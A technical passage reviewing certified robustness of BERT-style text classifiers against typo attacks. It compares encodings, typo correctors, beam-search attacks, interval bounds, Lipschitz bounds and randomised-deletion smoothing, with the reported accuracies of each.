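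Typo correctors can have the invariance too. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) introduced the type of corrector that Jones and colleagues use as a baseline. This corrector ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so BERT with it would also have a robust accuracy equal to its standard accuracy on this surface, provided that unrecognised words get a fixed replacement. But inserting or deleting a letter changes the corrector's input. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that their network recovered 99.0% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.7% with an extra letter and 85.7% with a missing one. Because the network takes the whole sentence as input, an extra or missing letter in one word can also alter its corrections of other words, so the short calculation no longer works.

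## Why the baselines get only an upper bound, and what the comparison shows

Jones and colleagues give an exact robust accuracy for BERT with an encoding, but only an attack accuracy for plain BERT, BERT with data augmentation and BERT behind a typo corrector. Nobody knows a practical way to compute robust accuracy for these three baselines when every word may contain a typo.

### The untried version

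A checker that treats the classifier as a black box can submit sentences and read the labels but can't look inside. Even if it has tried every version in B(x) except one and every label was right, the classifier could still be wrong on the last one. The checker can therefore be sure that the example is robust only after trying all of B(x), which for "the movie was miserable" means 431,842,320 sentences.

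Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the classifier can be correct on every version tried and still fail on the one that is left. Choosing at random helps little. If only one version fails, a checker that tries a random half of the versions will miss it half the time.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies the general problem. One example is a family of classifiers that give one label at a single point of the plane and the other label everywhere else. These classifiers are about as simple as possible, but no finite number of queries can certify them, because the special point could always be one the checker has not tried.

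Certification becomes possible when the checker knows more about the classifier, for example that it divides the plane along a straight line. Suppose the adversary may move a point anywhere within a diamond around it. If any part of the diamond lies across the line from the point, at least one corner does too, so the checker needs to query only the point and the four corners. Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set a witness set, because its labels show whether the adversary can change the answer. They prove that certification with a limited number of queries is impossible if the adversary can instead move the point anywhere within a disc, which has no corners.

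An encoding provides a witness set for text, with one version for each code in B_α(x). If the classifier gets one version right, it also gets every other version with the same code right, so the checker doesn't need to try those. But it can't skip a code, because g might be wrong on that one.

### Looking inside the classifier

The query argument does not apply to a checker that can read the network's parameters, because such a checker might find a shortcut. But Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the most harmful combination of replacements is NP-hard in general. A fast method that worked for every classifier would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

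Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers s₁, …, sₙ add up exactly to a target W. They turn it into an attack on a text with n words:

1. Word i has the number sᵢ as its vector, and its replacement has the number 0.
2. The classifier adds up the numbers of all the words.
3. The closer the total is to W, the higher the score for the label the attacker wants.

Keeping a word includes its number in the total, and replacing it leaves the number out. The best attack gives a total of exactly W if and only if some subset of the numbers adds up to W. (The formula printed in the proof selects the total furthest from W, which would be easy to find, but the accompanying text makes clear that the closest total is meant.) The construction needs only two versions of each word, chosen independently, so it fits an attack surface with the product form of ED1.

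*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves a similar result for transformer encoders, the type of network BERT is. The problem is to decide whether any input makes a given encoder produce a certain answer. If the input's length is limited and the limit is written in unary (a limit of 50 takes 50 symbols), the problem is NP-complete. Without a limit, no algorithm can solve it for every encoder in the class studied. These encoders use a simplified form of attention, and the input may be any string rather than a misspelling of a given sentence, so the result doesn't apply directly to BERT under ED1 typos.

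These results concern the worst case over all classifiers, and some classifiers are easy to check. If the effects of the replacements add up, the attacker can choose the best version of each word separately. Lei and colleagues also prove that replacements have diminishing returns in two simplified kinds of network, neither of which includes BERT. In those networks, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

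The general problem is still hard with encodings. If every word could reach two codes, a sentence of n words would have 2ⁿ code sequences, and the subset-sum construction would work with codes in place of words. The exact method is practical because most sentences have few reachable codes.

### Plain and augmented BERT

Plain BERT merges almost no inputs. WordPiece cuts a word into pieces that spell the word when joined, so different strings of ordinary letters give different subword sequences. The exception is a word that becomes the "unknown" marker, which should be rare because single letters are usually in the vocabulary. The 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" therefore reach the network as almost as many different inputs.

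Data augmentation changes the network's parameters but not its inputs. It may make BERT more likely to give similar inputs the same label, but it doesn't guarantee this, so a checker still has to try every version of an input.

Training on typos also has an unreliable effect on accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared augmentation with adversarial training, which repeatedly adds misspelt reviews that fool the current classifier. After two chosen edits per review, plain BERT scored 24.6%, BERT with adversarial training 20.2%, and BERT with augmentation 15.8%. Both defences had a low error rate in training but did not generalise to typos in new words.

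### The typo corrector

A typo corrector merges inputs, since many misspellings of "movie" may come out as "movie". Some of this merging is easy to calculate because the corrector ignores the order of a word's inner letters. An extra letter therefore gives the same input wherever it is inserted, and swaps give the same input as the original word. This reduces the 182 versions of "movie" to 105 different inputs: 26 from insertions, 3 from deletions, 75 from substitutions and 1 from the original and its swaps.

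The whole sentence has 53 × 105 × 53 × 209 = 61,643,505 inputs to check, about a seventh of the original number. At 1,000 predictions a second, this would take 17 hours instead of five days. That might be feasible for one four-word sentence, but not for a test set of longer texts.

The corrector probably turns these 61.6 million inputs into far fewer corrected sentences, and BERT would need to classify only those. But the corrector reads the whole sentence in both directions, so a typo in "was" can change how it corrects "movie". The possible corrections therefore can't be worked out one word at a time, and the only sure way to find every corrected sentence is to run the corrector on every combination of typos.

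The same corrector could be certified if it worked on one word at a time, because it would then be an encoding function π and the exact algorithm would apply unchanged. A researcher would run it on the 728 misspellings and originals of the four words, list the distinct outputs for each word, and classify every combination of outputs.

The encoding of Jones and colleagues already contains such a corrector. If every vocabulary word had its own cluster, π would leave known words alone and replace each unknown string with the most frequent word that could have produced it by a typo. Many simple spelling correctors work in much the same way. Whether a defence can be certified therefore depends on its structure, not on whether it is called a "corrector" or a "heuristic".

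A certifiable defence can still be a poor one, however. A corrector that ignored context would make more mistakes, and an adversary might be able to make it output many different words. Its robust accuracy could be computed exactly but might be low.

### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues had already noticed that a corrector should give an attacker few different outputs to choose from. They measured this with a quantity called sensitivity. For a corrector W and the n permitted alterations s′₁, …, s′ₙ of a sentence s, it is

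S = E_s [ #distinct(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n ],

where V turns the corrected text into the classifier's input, and E_s is the average over sentences. In their experiment they picked one word at random in each sentence, tried all its typos of a given type, and counted the different results.

The table compares three ways of handling a word that the corrector does not recognise. The figures are percentages, measured with all types of edit allowed, and the last two columns give BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

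| Unrecognised words | Words wrongly corrected | Sensitivity | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Passed to a second corrector | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing unrecognised words with "a" caused the most correction errors, but it also gave the highest accuracy under attack because it left the attacker with the fewest options. Jones and colleagues later described a similar conflict between fidelity and stability.

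Sensitivity is close to their stability score, which also averages a count of distinct outputs, but sensitivity is harder to interpret because it divides by n. Swapping inner letters never changes this corrector's input, so all the swaps of a word give one output and don't help the attacker. Yet with "a" as the replacement, sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, which do real damage. A word has only a few possible swaps but more than a hundred possible insertions, so one output is a much larger share of the swaps than of the insertions. Counting the reachable codes, |B_π(w)|, avoids this problem.

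Sensitivity also describes typos in one word while the rest of the sentence is clean. Multiplying the counts for the words gives the count for the sentence if an encoding treats each word separately, but not if a corrector uses context.

No such shortcut is necessary when the adversary may make only one edit. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit, so the 75.0% in the table is the corrector's exact robust accuracy on their one-edit surface. For two edits, they kept the most harmful first edit and tried every second edit in the remaining words, so the 68.0% for the same corrector is only an upper bound.

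### The beam search

To attack the baselines, Jones and colleagues used a beam search, which alters a sentence one word at a time. At each word, it tries a few typos on each partly altered sentence it has kept, then keeps the five resulting sentences that look most harmful. Keeping five gives it some chance of finding typos that work only in combination, which a search that keeps only the best sentence would often miss.

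It is unclear how many typos the search tries per word. The main text gives a maximum equal to the length of the word. According to the appendix, the search tries four random typos if the word has fewer than five letters and every deletion if it has more than five. The appendix does not cover words of exactly five letters. It also gives an upper limit of min{4, length − 2}, which contradicts this rule for a nine-letter word, which has seven possible deletions but a limit of four, and for a three-letter word, which gets four random typos but has a limit of one. Replacing "min" with "max" would fix both cases.

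Another possibility is that the search tries every typo of a short word but only deletions in a long one. The instructions in Jones and colleagues' published code suggest this, because they use an option named "LongDeleteShortAll" for the attack.

Under any of these rules, the search covers a tiny part of the attack surface. For "the movie was miserable", the appendix's rule gives fewer than 100 sentences, even if the search can also leave each word unchanged and tries four typos of "movie". Trying every typo of the three shorter words raises the total to only about 1,400.

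Trying only deletions in long words also leaves out the more harmful edits. When Pruthi and colleagues allowed one edit of a single type, BERT's accuracy was 59.2% after a deletion, 54.3% after a keyboard substitution and 46.2% after an insertion. Including insertions in long words would presumably have lowered the baselines' scores further.

### The results

The table gives the percentages Jones and colleagues report for all six tasks. "Attack" is accuracy after the beam search, and "robust" is exact robust accuracy, except for the few examples with more than 10,000 code sequences.

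| System | Score | Average | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 86.2 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 71.1 |
| | Attack | 6.6 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| BERT with augmentation | Standard | 83.1 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 |
| | Attack | 12.2 | 17.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| BERT with corrector | Standard | 78.2 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 54.9 |
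| | Attack | 35.3 | 53.2 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| Connected components | Standard | 72.7 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 52.7 |
| | Attack | 70.6 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 62.6 | 71.5 | 47.3 |
| | Robust | 70.0 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 46.6 |
| Agglomerative clusters | Standard | 76.1 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 |
| | Attack | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 65.3 | 74.5 | 52.7 |
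| | Robust | 71.3 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 49.8 |

Plain BERT is almost useless against this adversary. Augmentation helps on four tasks but lowers accuracy under attack on MRPC from 10.0% to 1.0%. The corrector is clearly the best of the baselines, but attacks still cut its accuracy by more than half.

Agglomerative clusters keep most of their accuracy under attack, but on clean text their accuracy is on average 10.1 points lower than plain BERT's. The gap is only 3.9 points on MRPC, where two passages with the same meaning often share many words. It is 15.5 points on MNLI and 11.9 on RTE, where the answer can depend on a single word that the encoding may have merged with another.

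On RTE, both clustering methods guarantee a lower accuracy than a program could get by ignoring the text. RTE has two labels, so a program that always gave the more common one would have a robust accuracy of at least 50%, since no typo could affect it. Agglomerative clusters have a robust accuracy of 49.8%, and connected components 46.6%. On MNLI, 62.8% is well above the roughly one third expected from guessing among three labels, but far below BERT's 84.6% on clean text.

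On average, the corrector's standard accuracy is 2.1 points higher than that of agglomerative clusters, but it is lower on MRPC and RTE. One likely reason is that the corrector recognises only 10,000 words, learned separately for each task, and replaces all others with "a", so it also discards information from clean text.

Whether the encoding increases the number of correct answers depends on how often attacks occur. Based on the averages, agglomerative clusters give more correct answers than plain BERT when an adversary alters more than about 14% of the inputs, and more than the corrector when that share exceeds about 6%. Stronger attacks on the baselines would lower both thresholds.

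### Comparing an exact score with an upper bound

The 71.3% for agglomerative clusters and the 35.3% for the corrector are different kinds of figure, but they still prove which system is more robust on these test sets. The corrector's robust accuracy can't exceed its attack accuracy, so

robust accuracy of the corrector ≤ 35.3 < 71.3 = robust accuracy of agglomerative clusters.

The true lead is therefore at least 36 points, and a better attack on the corrector could only raise that figure. The same reasoning applies to each task, and the lead is at least 27.5 points on SST-2 and at least 50.8 on MRPC.

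The comparison would have been inconclusive if the corrector had scored, say, 75% under attack, because its robust accuracy could still have been above or below 71.3%. Only a stronger attack or an exact calculation could have settled which. Accuracy under attack can be well above robust accuracy. One of Zhang and colleagues' own networks kept 68.1% accuracy on film reviews under the HotFlip attack, but it classified every permitted version correctly for only 55.1% of the reviews. A rival with an exact robust accuracy of 60% would have seemed worse than this network if compared with the 68.1%, although it was more robust.

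Two attack accuracies can't show which defence is more robust, however far apart they are, because the attack may work better against one defence than the other. If Jones and colleagues had reported only the beam-search results, 73.4% against 35.3%, the encoding would have looked more robust, but those results wouldn't have proved it.

Later work suggests that the corrector's bound was loose. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack three similar systems on SST-2: a publicly available fine-tuned BERT, the same BERT behind a corrector they trained, and a BERT they trained on agglomerative codes. Charmer could change each word only once and could not change its first or last letter. These rules are similar to ED1's, although Charmer also could not change words of fewer than four letters. Converting their success rates gives these percentages.

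| System | Standard accuracy | Attack success rate | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.43 | 96.65 | 3.1 |
| BERT with corrector | 88.53 | 70.34 | 26.3 |
| Agglomerative clusters | 83.94 | 0.96 | 83.1 |

The corrector's attack accuracy of 26.3% is about half of the 53.2% that Jones and colleagues found with their beam search. The two corrector systems differ, so the new figure is not strictly an upper bound on the old system's robust accuracy, but it shows how much attack accuracy can depend on the attack. By contrast, no new attack under the ED1 rules can lower the 80.7% that Jones and colleagues computed for their own encoded classifier on SST-2.

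### What the beam search missed

For the encodings, Jones and colleagues have both attack accuracy and exact robust accuracy, so they can measure how good the attack was. With agglomerative clusters, the two differ by 2.1 points on average. The difference comes from examples that the beam search failed to break even though a harmful combination of typos existed.

Even the worst typos could lower accuracy only a little, so that figure is larger than it sounds. The table shows how many points of accuracy the agglomerative encoding loses to the worst typos, and how much of that loss the beam search found.

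| Task | True loss | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| MRPC | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| QQP | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| MNLI | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| QNLI | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| RTE | 9.4 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Average | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

On average, the beam search failed to find over 40% of the true loss, even though a typical sentence has only a few reachable codes. It tries so few typos per word that it can easily miss the one that leads to a different code.

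Subtracting 2.1 points from the baselines' scores would not be a valid correction. For 45.9% of the examples, the agglomerative encoding gives every version the same code, so there is nothing for an attack to miss. The baselines have no such protection, and the beam search tries a far smaller share of the inputs that can reach them. The gap between attack accuracy and exact robust accuracy is therefore unknown for all three baselines. It is at most 6.6 points for plain BERT, which has only that much accuracy left, but could be as much as 35.3 points for the corrector.

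### Changing γ

Jones and colleagues also used the exact calculation to measure how robust accuracy on SST-2 changes with γ, the weight that agglomerative clustering gives to fidelity. At γ = 0, which gives connected components, standard accuracy is 80.6% and robust accuracy is 80.1%, and the difference comes from words outside the vocabulary. As γ grows, BERT can distinguish more words and standard accuracy rises, but the adversary can also reach more codes, so the gap widens. Robust accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls.

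At γ = 0.3, standard accuracy is 2.5 points higher than with connected components, while robust accuracy is only 0.6 points higher. On this task, the more complicated clustering therefore helps mostly on clean text.

A value that works for film reviews may not be the best for other tasks. On QQP, agglomerative clusters have lower robust accuracy than connected components (81.4% against 82.2%). They do better on the other four tasks, by 1.4 to 3.2 points, but the largest gain is on RTE, whose test set of 277 examples is too small for a 3.2-point difference to be reliable.

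### Limiting the number of typos

With agglomerative clusters, average accuracy falls from 76.1% to 71.3% as the limit on altered words rises from zero to four, and it stays at 71.3% for higher limits. Jones and colleagues test against the full attack surface, which is far larger than the one for four words, but this choice makes little difference to the encoding's accuracy.

The number of words the adversary can alter matters a great deal for the baselines. On film reviews, plain BERT scored 45.8% after one edit in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, but only 8.7% when Jones and colleagues let the adversary alter every word. A test with only one or two typos would therefore make the encoding's lead look smaller. On SST-2, the encoding would probably still be ahead of the corrector, since its 80.7% covers every version that Pruthi and colleagues allowed, while their corrector scored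 75.0% against a single edit. But Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on fewer reviews, which may account for some of the 5.7-point difference.

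## Guarantees for models without an encoding step

An encoding lowers BERT's standard accuracy by about ten points because the classifier can't distinguish words that share a code. Other methods give guarantees without merging any words. They produce a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of the exact figure, and their guarantees cover a limited number of edits in the whole text rather than one in every word. Most also need a specially trained classifier, so they usually lower standard accuracy too.

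### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation sends a range for each input value through a network instead of a single number. It uses simple arithmetic to compute a range for each output of the first layer, then of each later layer, and finally for each label's score. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted input can change the answer.

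Huang and colleagues applied this to text in 2019, for networks that read letters and an adversary who may replace up to δ letters with keyboard neighbours. The network represents each letter as a vector and joins the vectors into one long list of numbers for the sentence. If any letter may change, the simplest approach, giving each number its own range, would also allow all the letters to change at once, which is far more than δ replacements.

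Huang and colleagues therefore enclose the permitted sentences in a tighter shape, a simplex. Let x be the list of numbers for the original sentence, and let p₁, …, p_M be the lists for the M versions with one replaced letter. The corners of the simplex are x and the points

vₘ = x + δ(pₘ − x).

Each corner other than x is a single replacement stretched by a factor of δ. Every sentence with up to δ replacements lies inside the simplex. For example, if δ = 2 and the adversary makes the first two replacements together, the result is

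x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x) = ½v₁ + ½v₂,

which is halfway between two corners.

The certificate then takes four steps:

1. Run each corner through the first layer and record the lowest and highest value of each output.
2. For a later layer that computes Wz + b from inputs z between l and u, take W⁺l + W⁻u + b as the lower bound and W⁺u + W⁻l + b as the upper bound. W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones.
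3. Apply the activation function to both bounds. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never falls as its input rises, so the results are still valid bounds.
4. Certify the sentence if the correct label wins even with its lowest score against the highest scores of the others.

The bounds are sound but can be much too wide. Suppose a layer outputs a, between 2 and 4, and b, between 1 and 3, and the correct label's lead is a − b. Interval arithmetic puts the lead between −1 and 3, so certification fails. But if b always equals a − 1, the lead is always 1 and the classifier is never wrong. The ranges omit how a and b vary together, and each further layer can add to the error.

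For this reason, interval bounds certify few sentences for an ordinary network. Huang and colleagues train the network to have narrow bounds by adding an error term computed from the worst-case scores in step 4. Robust accuracy was then 87.1% on AG-News texts with up to two replacements, half a percentage point below standard accuracy, and 73.1% on SST reviews with up to three.

These figures come from checking every version, which took up to 260,282 runs for a single AG-News text. The interval certificates were close to the exact figures for this network and took only the equivalent of two runs, plus a pass through the first layer for each single-letter replacement.

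Certification also depends on the distance between the word vectors. In an experiment with synonyms, Huang and colleagues switched to vectors that place synonyms closer together, which makes the simplex smaller. The number of reviews they could certify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a network with ordinary training.

The simplex shrinks as δ gets smaller, so it can give tighter guarantees when the adversary has a limited budget of edits. Methods that give each word a separate range cannot, because those ranges allow every word to change at once. In their appendix, Jones and colleagues wrongly apply this limitation to existing certification methods in general, including the one that uses the simplex.

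### Why interval bounds do not work for BERT under typos

The simplex requires every version of a sentence to have the same length. Inserting a letter lengthens the list of numbers and shifts every later letter by one position, so the lists no longer line up.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues got around this by running every one-edit version up to the layer that adds up all the positions. That layer's output has the same size for every text, so they could compute ranges there. But this takes about as long as an exact check, and it works only for one edit because the ranges can't be scaled up by δ.

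With BERT, input lengths in subwords can differ even if the adversary only replaces letters, since "nature" is one subword and "natuee" is three. Jones and colleagues also point to BERT's activation function, which dips slightly below zero before it rises, so its lowest value over a range can fall in the middle rather than at either end. They say this makes the bounds intractable, which seems too strong, because a program can easily account for a single dip.

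Depth is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues used networks with one convolutional layer and expected the bounds to get looser with more layers. The BERT model that Jones and colleagues use has twelve layers, each with several steps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention later work that computes bounds for transformers, but it covers synonym substitutions, which leave the number of words unchanged.

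### Combining search with intervals

Zhang and colleagues used intervals only for replacements, the edits to which intervals are suited. Their training method, A3T, takes a list of permitted transformations with a limit for each, such as up to two swaps of adjacent letters and up to two keyboard-neighbour replacements. During training, it searches for the most harmful insertions, deletions or swaps, then builds a simplex around each resulting text to cover the replacements.

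On SST-2 reviews with up to one insertion and one replacement, A3T raised a character-level network's robust accuracy from 24.4% to 55.2%, while training on HotFlip's typos raised it to only 33.4%. A3T lowered standard accuracy from 77.0% to 71.6%.

A3T does not produce certificates, because its search may miss the worst insertion. Zhang and colleagues found the robust accuracies by trying every version of each text, so they could test only small attack surfaces. A text of 300 letters, for example, has more than 20 billion versions with up to four deletions and one replacement.

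### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to get a guarantee is to calculate how far a single edit can move the classifier's scores. A function is Lipschitz if its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. LipsLev (Abad Rocamora et al., 2025) calculates such a multiple for convolutional networks that take characters as input. The accuracy it certified for one edit was well below the exact robust accuracy, but the method also works for two or more edits.

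Let g(P) be the margin for a text P, meaning the score of the correct label y minus the score of a rival label ŷ. The theorem states that for any two texts P and Q,

|g(P) − g(Q)| ≤ G · d(P, Q),

where d is the Levenshtein distance and

G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E).

In words, one edit can change the margin by at most G, and k edits can change it by at most kG. The factors in G follow the edit through the network:

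- M(E) is the most that one edit can change the letters' vectors. This is either the length of the longest vector, for an insertion or deletion, or the greatest distance between two vectors, for a replacement.
- M(K) is the most that a convolutional layer can enlarge the change. A layer with a window of q positions uses each letter up to q times, so M(K) adds up the sizes of the q weight matrices.
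- ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ measures how strongly the last layer turns a change into a difference between the two labels' scores.

Multiplying the factors requires a distance that works between layers, where the network has sequences of vectors instead of letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, an extension of the Levenshtein distance. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. The ERP distance covers insertions and deletions, so the method can compare texts of different lengths, which interval bounds cannot do.

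The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, and is the number of edits that provably leave the label unchanged. Suppose a network with one convolutional layer has M(E) = 2, M(K) = 1.5 and ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ = 0.5, so G = 1.5. A review with a margin of 4.1 has a certified radius of 2, since 4.1 / 1.5 is about 2.7. A review with a margin of 1.2 has a radius of 0, even if no single edit would change its label. With more than two labels, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed against each rival label.

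G is pessimistic because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, and there may be no real edit that reaches all of them at once. With ordinary training on SST-2, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the method measures the length of a vector, and LipsLev certified no reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its bound during training, so that G cannot exceed 1. This reduced standard accuracy on their validation reviews from 86–89% to 63–67%.

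They also tried penalizing a large G. One network trained this way gave almost every review the same label, yet LipsLev certified 55.7% of the reviews at one edit. The best result among the networks with G limited to 1 was 10.7% on the same reviews. A high certified accuracy therefore means little unless it is above the score of a program that ignores the text.

### Two edits

The table gives LipsLev's best result at two edits for each dataset, in percent. The figures for Fake-News come from only 50 articles.

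| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy, two edits | Certified accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 69.57 | 52.20 | 6.80 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

On SST-2 the guarantee is practically useless. It is close to the attack accuracy only on Fake-News, where LipsLev can also certify larger distances. On 1,000 articles, one version of the network had a certified accuracy of 76.0% at two edits, 38.5% at four and 4.3% at ten.

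The length of the articles probably explains much of this. The network sums its outputs over all positions, so a long text can have a large margin, while the limit on the effect of one edit is the same for texts of any length. Length also mattered within datasets. The SST-2 reviews that LipsLev certified at one edit averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for the others.

LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It needs only one run of the network, which took 0.0008 to 0.017 seconds per text. Checking all one-edit versions exactly took from about 2 seconds for an SST-2 review to 20 minutes for a Fake-News article. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the gain as four to seven orders of magnitude, but their reported times give a speedup of about 900 to 138,000 times, which is three to five orders.

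They give three reasons why the method does not yet work for transformers. A tokenizer can turn one edit into several changed subwords, and nobody has a bound on how much its output can change. Without a tokenizer, transformers have to classify text letter by letter, which they do poorly. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no G to divide by. Researchers have modified image transformers to have a finite constant, but it is hard to do the same for Levenshtein distance.

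Depth is a problem for these models too, since both standard and certified accuracy fell when Abad Rocamora and colleagues increased the number of convolutional layers from one to four.

### Randomised deletion

Interval and Lipschitz bounds depend on the details of the network. Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT or any other model. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a small change to the text cannot alter the result.

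The version for edit distance is *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which deletes each element of the input independently with a fixed probability p. This team is different from the Huang and colleagues who developed interval bounds for text. They designed *RS-Del* to detect malicious software, where the elements are bytes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text and to more than two labels, with whole words as the elements.

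Random deletion gives a guarantee because two similar texts have many subsequences in common. Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability p = 90%, and an adversary changes "the movie was miserable" to "the movie was misreable". Whenever the procedure deletes the last word, the same words remain from both texts, such as "the movie" or just "was". Only 10% of the copies keep the last word, so the typo can change at most 10% of the votes.

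If the adversary changes r words, the procedure deletes all of them in a fraction pʳ of the copies, so the vote share of any label can change by at most 1 − pʳ. The same limit holds for insertions and deletions, because the two texts still have a long subsequence in common and the procedure often deletes everything else. Random deletions alone can therefore protect against all three kinds of edit. The proof in *RS-Del* uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts.

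Let μ₁ be the vote share of the winning label and μ₂ that of the runner-up. In the worst case, the winner loses 1 − pʳ and the runner-up gains as much. The label is therefore safe if

μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ 2(1 − pʳ),

and solving for r gives the certified radius in *CERT-ED*:

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2)⌋.

With p = 90%, a vote of 95% to 3% gives a radius of 5, and a vote of 70% to 28% gives a radius of 2.

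The formula also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, r can't exceed log_p(½), so the largest possible radius is 3 for p = 80%, 6 for p = 90% and 13 for p = 95%. A larger radius requires more deletion, which leaves the classifier with less text. In the malware experiments of Huang and colleagues, 91% of files were correctly classified with a guarantee against up to 128 byte edits. With a simple majority vote, that radius requires deleting at least 99.46% of each file. At that rate, a program of a million bytes would still have over 5,000 bytes left, but a typical film review would have only a few characters.

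### What the vote certifies

The certificate holds only with a stated confidence because the vote shares are estimated. Computing them exactly would require trying all 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions from a text of n words, which is feasible only for very short texts. Huang and colleagues classify 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the vote shares. They use a lower confidence bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's, so that each certificate is valid with at least 95% probability.

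When the vote is clear, raising the confidence level barely lowers the bound. If all 4,000 copies get the same label, a one-sided lower bound on that label's true share is 99.93% at 95% confidence and 99.83% at 99.9% confidence. Texts of up to twelve words don't need sampling, because they have at most 4,096 sets of deletions. Trying them all would take fewer runs than the sampling and give a certificate without statistical uncertainty.

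The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is the vote over copies with deletions. If the operator of a spam filter runs the original model once on the full message, the certificate doesn't cover the result. For the guarantee to hold, the operator has to use the vote for every message, which takes 1,000 runs per prediction at the settings above.

### Words, letters and subwords

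An edit in *CERT-ED* inserts, deletes or replaces a whole word, where a word is any string between spaces. A typo inside a word counts as one replacement, however many letters it changes. A radius of 2 therefore covers any typos in up to two words, including changes to first and last letters. Splitting a word with a space counts as two edits, because it replaces one word and inserts another.

The certificate also covers replacing "good" with "bad", so a smoothed classifier with a radius of 1 for "a good film" must give "a bad film" the same label. A large radius is therefore not always desirable in sentiment analysis.

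The table gives Huang and colleagues' main results for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news. The last column gives the maximum radius that the deletion rate allows.

| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Maximum radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
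| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

The classifier loses surprisingly little accuracy for one that sees at most a fifth of the words. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with random deletions, which helps. The tasks also suit the method, since a spam message usually contains many signs that it is spam. Accuracy drops most on IMDB, perhaps because a review's sentiment can depend on one word such as "not". For spam and LUN, the median radius is the highest possible at that deletion rate.

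With a fixed deletion rate of 90%, about 38 words of an average SatNews article remain, but only 4 of an average AG-News text. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead adjusts the rate to the input, for example according to its length, and extends the proof to cover varying rates. It reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because each additional edit in *CERT-ED* multiplies the number of covered texts by one million to ten million.

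Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested RS-Del on letters, using the networks they had trained for LipsLev. At two edits on SST-2, RS-Del certified up to 4.86% of reviews, compared with 1.83% for LipsLev. This contradicts the claim in their main text that LipsLev is the only practical method beyond one edit, though it may be the only deterministic one. On AG-News, RS-Del certified at most 0.90%, compared with 13.93% for LipsLev. However, the test put RS-Del at a disadvantage, because smoothing generally works badly with networks that were not trained on texts with deletions.

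### Why deletion cannot cover a typo in every word

The ED1 surface allows a typo in each of a sentence's n words, so a *CERT-ED* certificate would need a radius of n. By the formula above, pⁿ would then have to be at least ½. Since pⁿ is also the share of copies in which the procedure deletes every word, at least half of the votes would come from empty copies. These all get the same label, so the smoothed classifier would in effect give that label to every text of n words.

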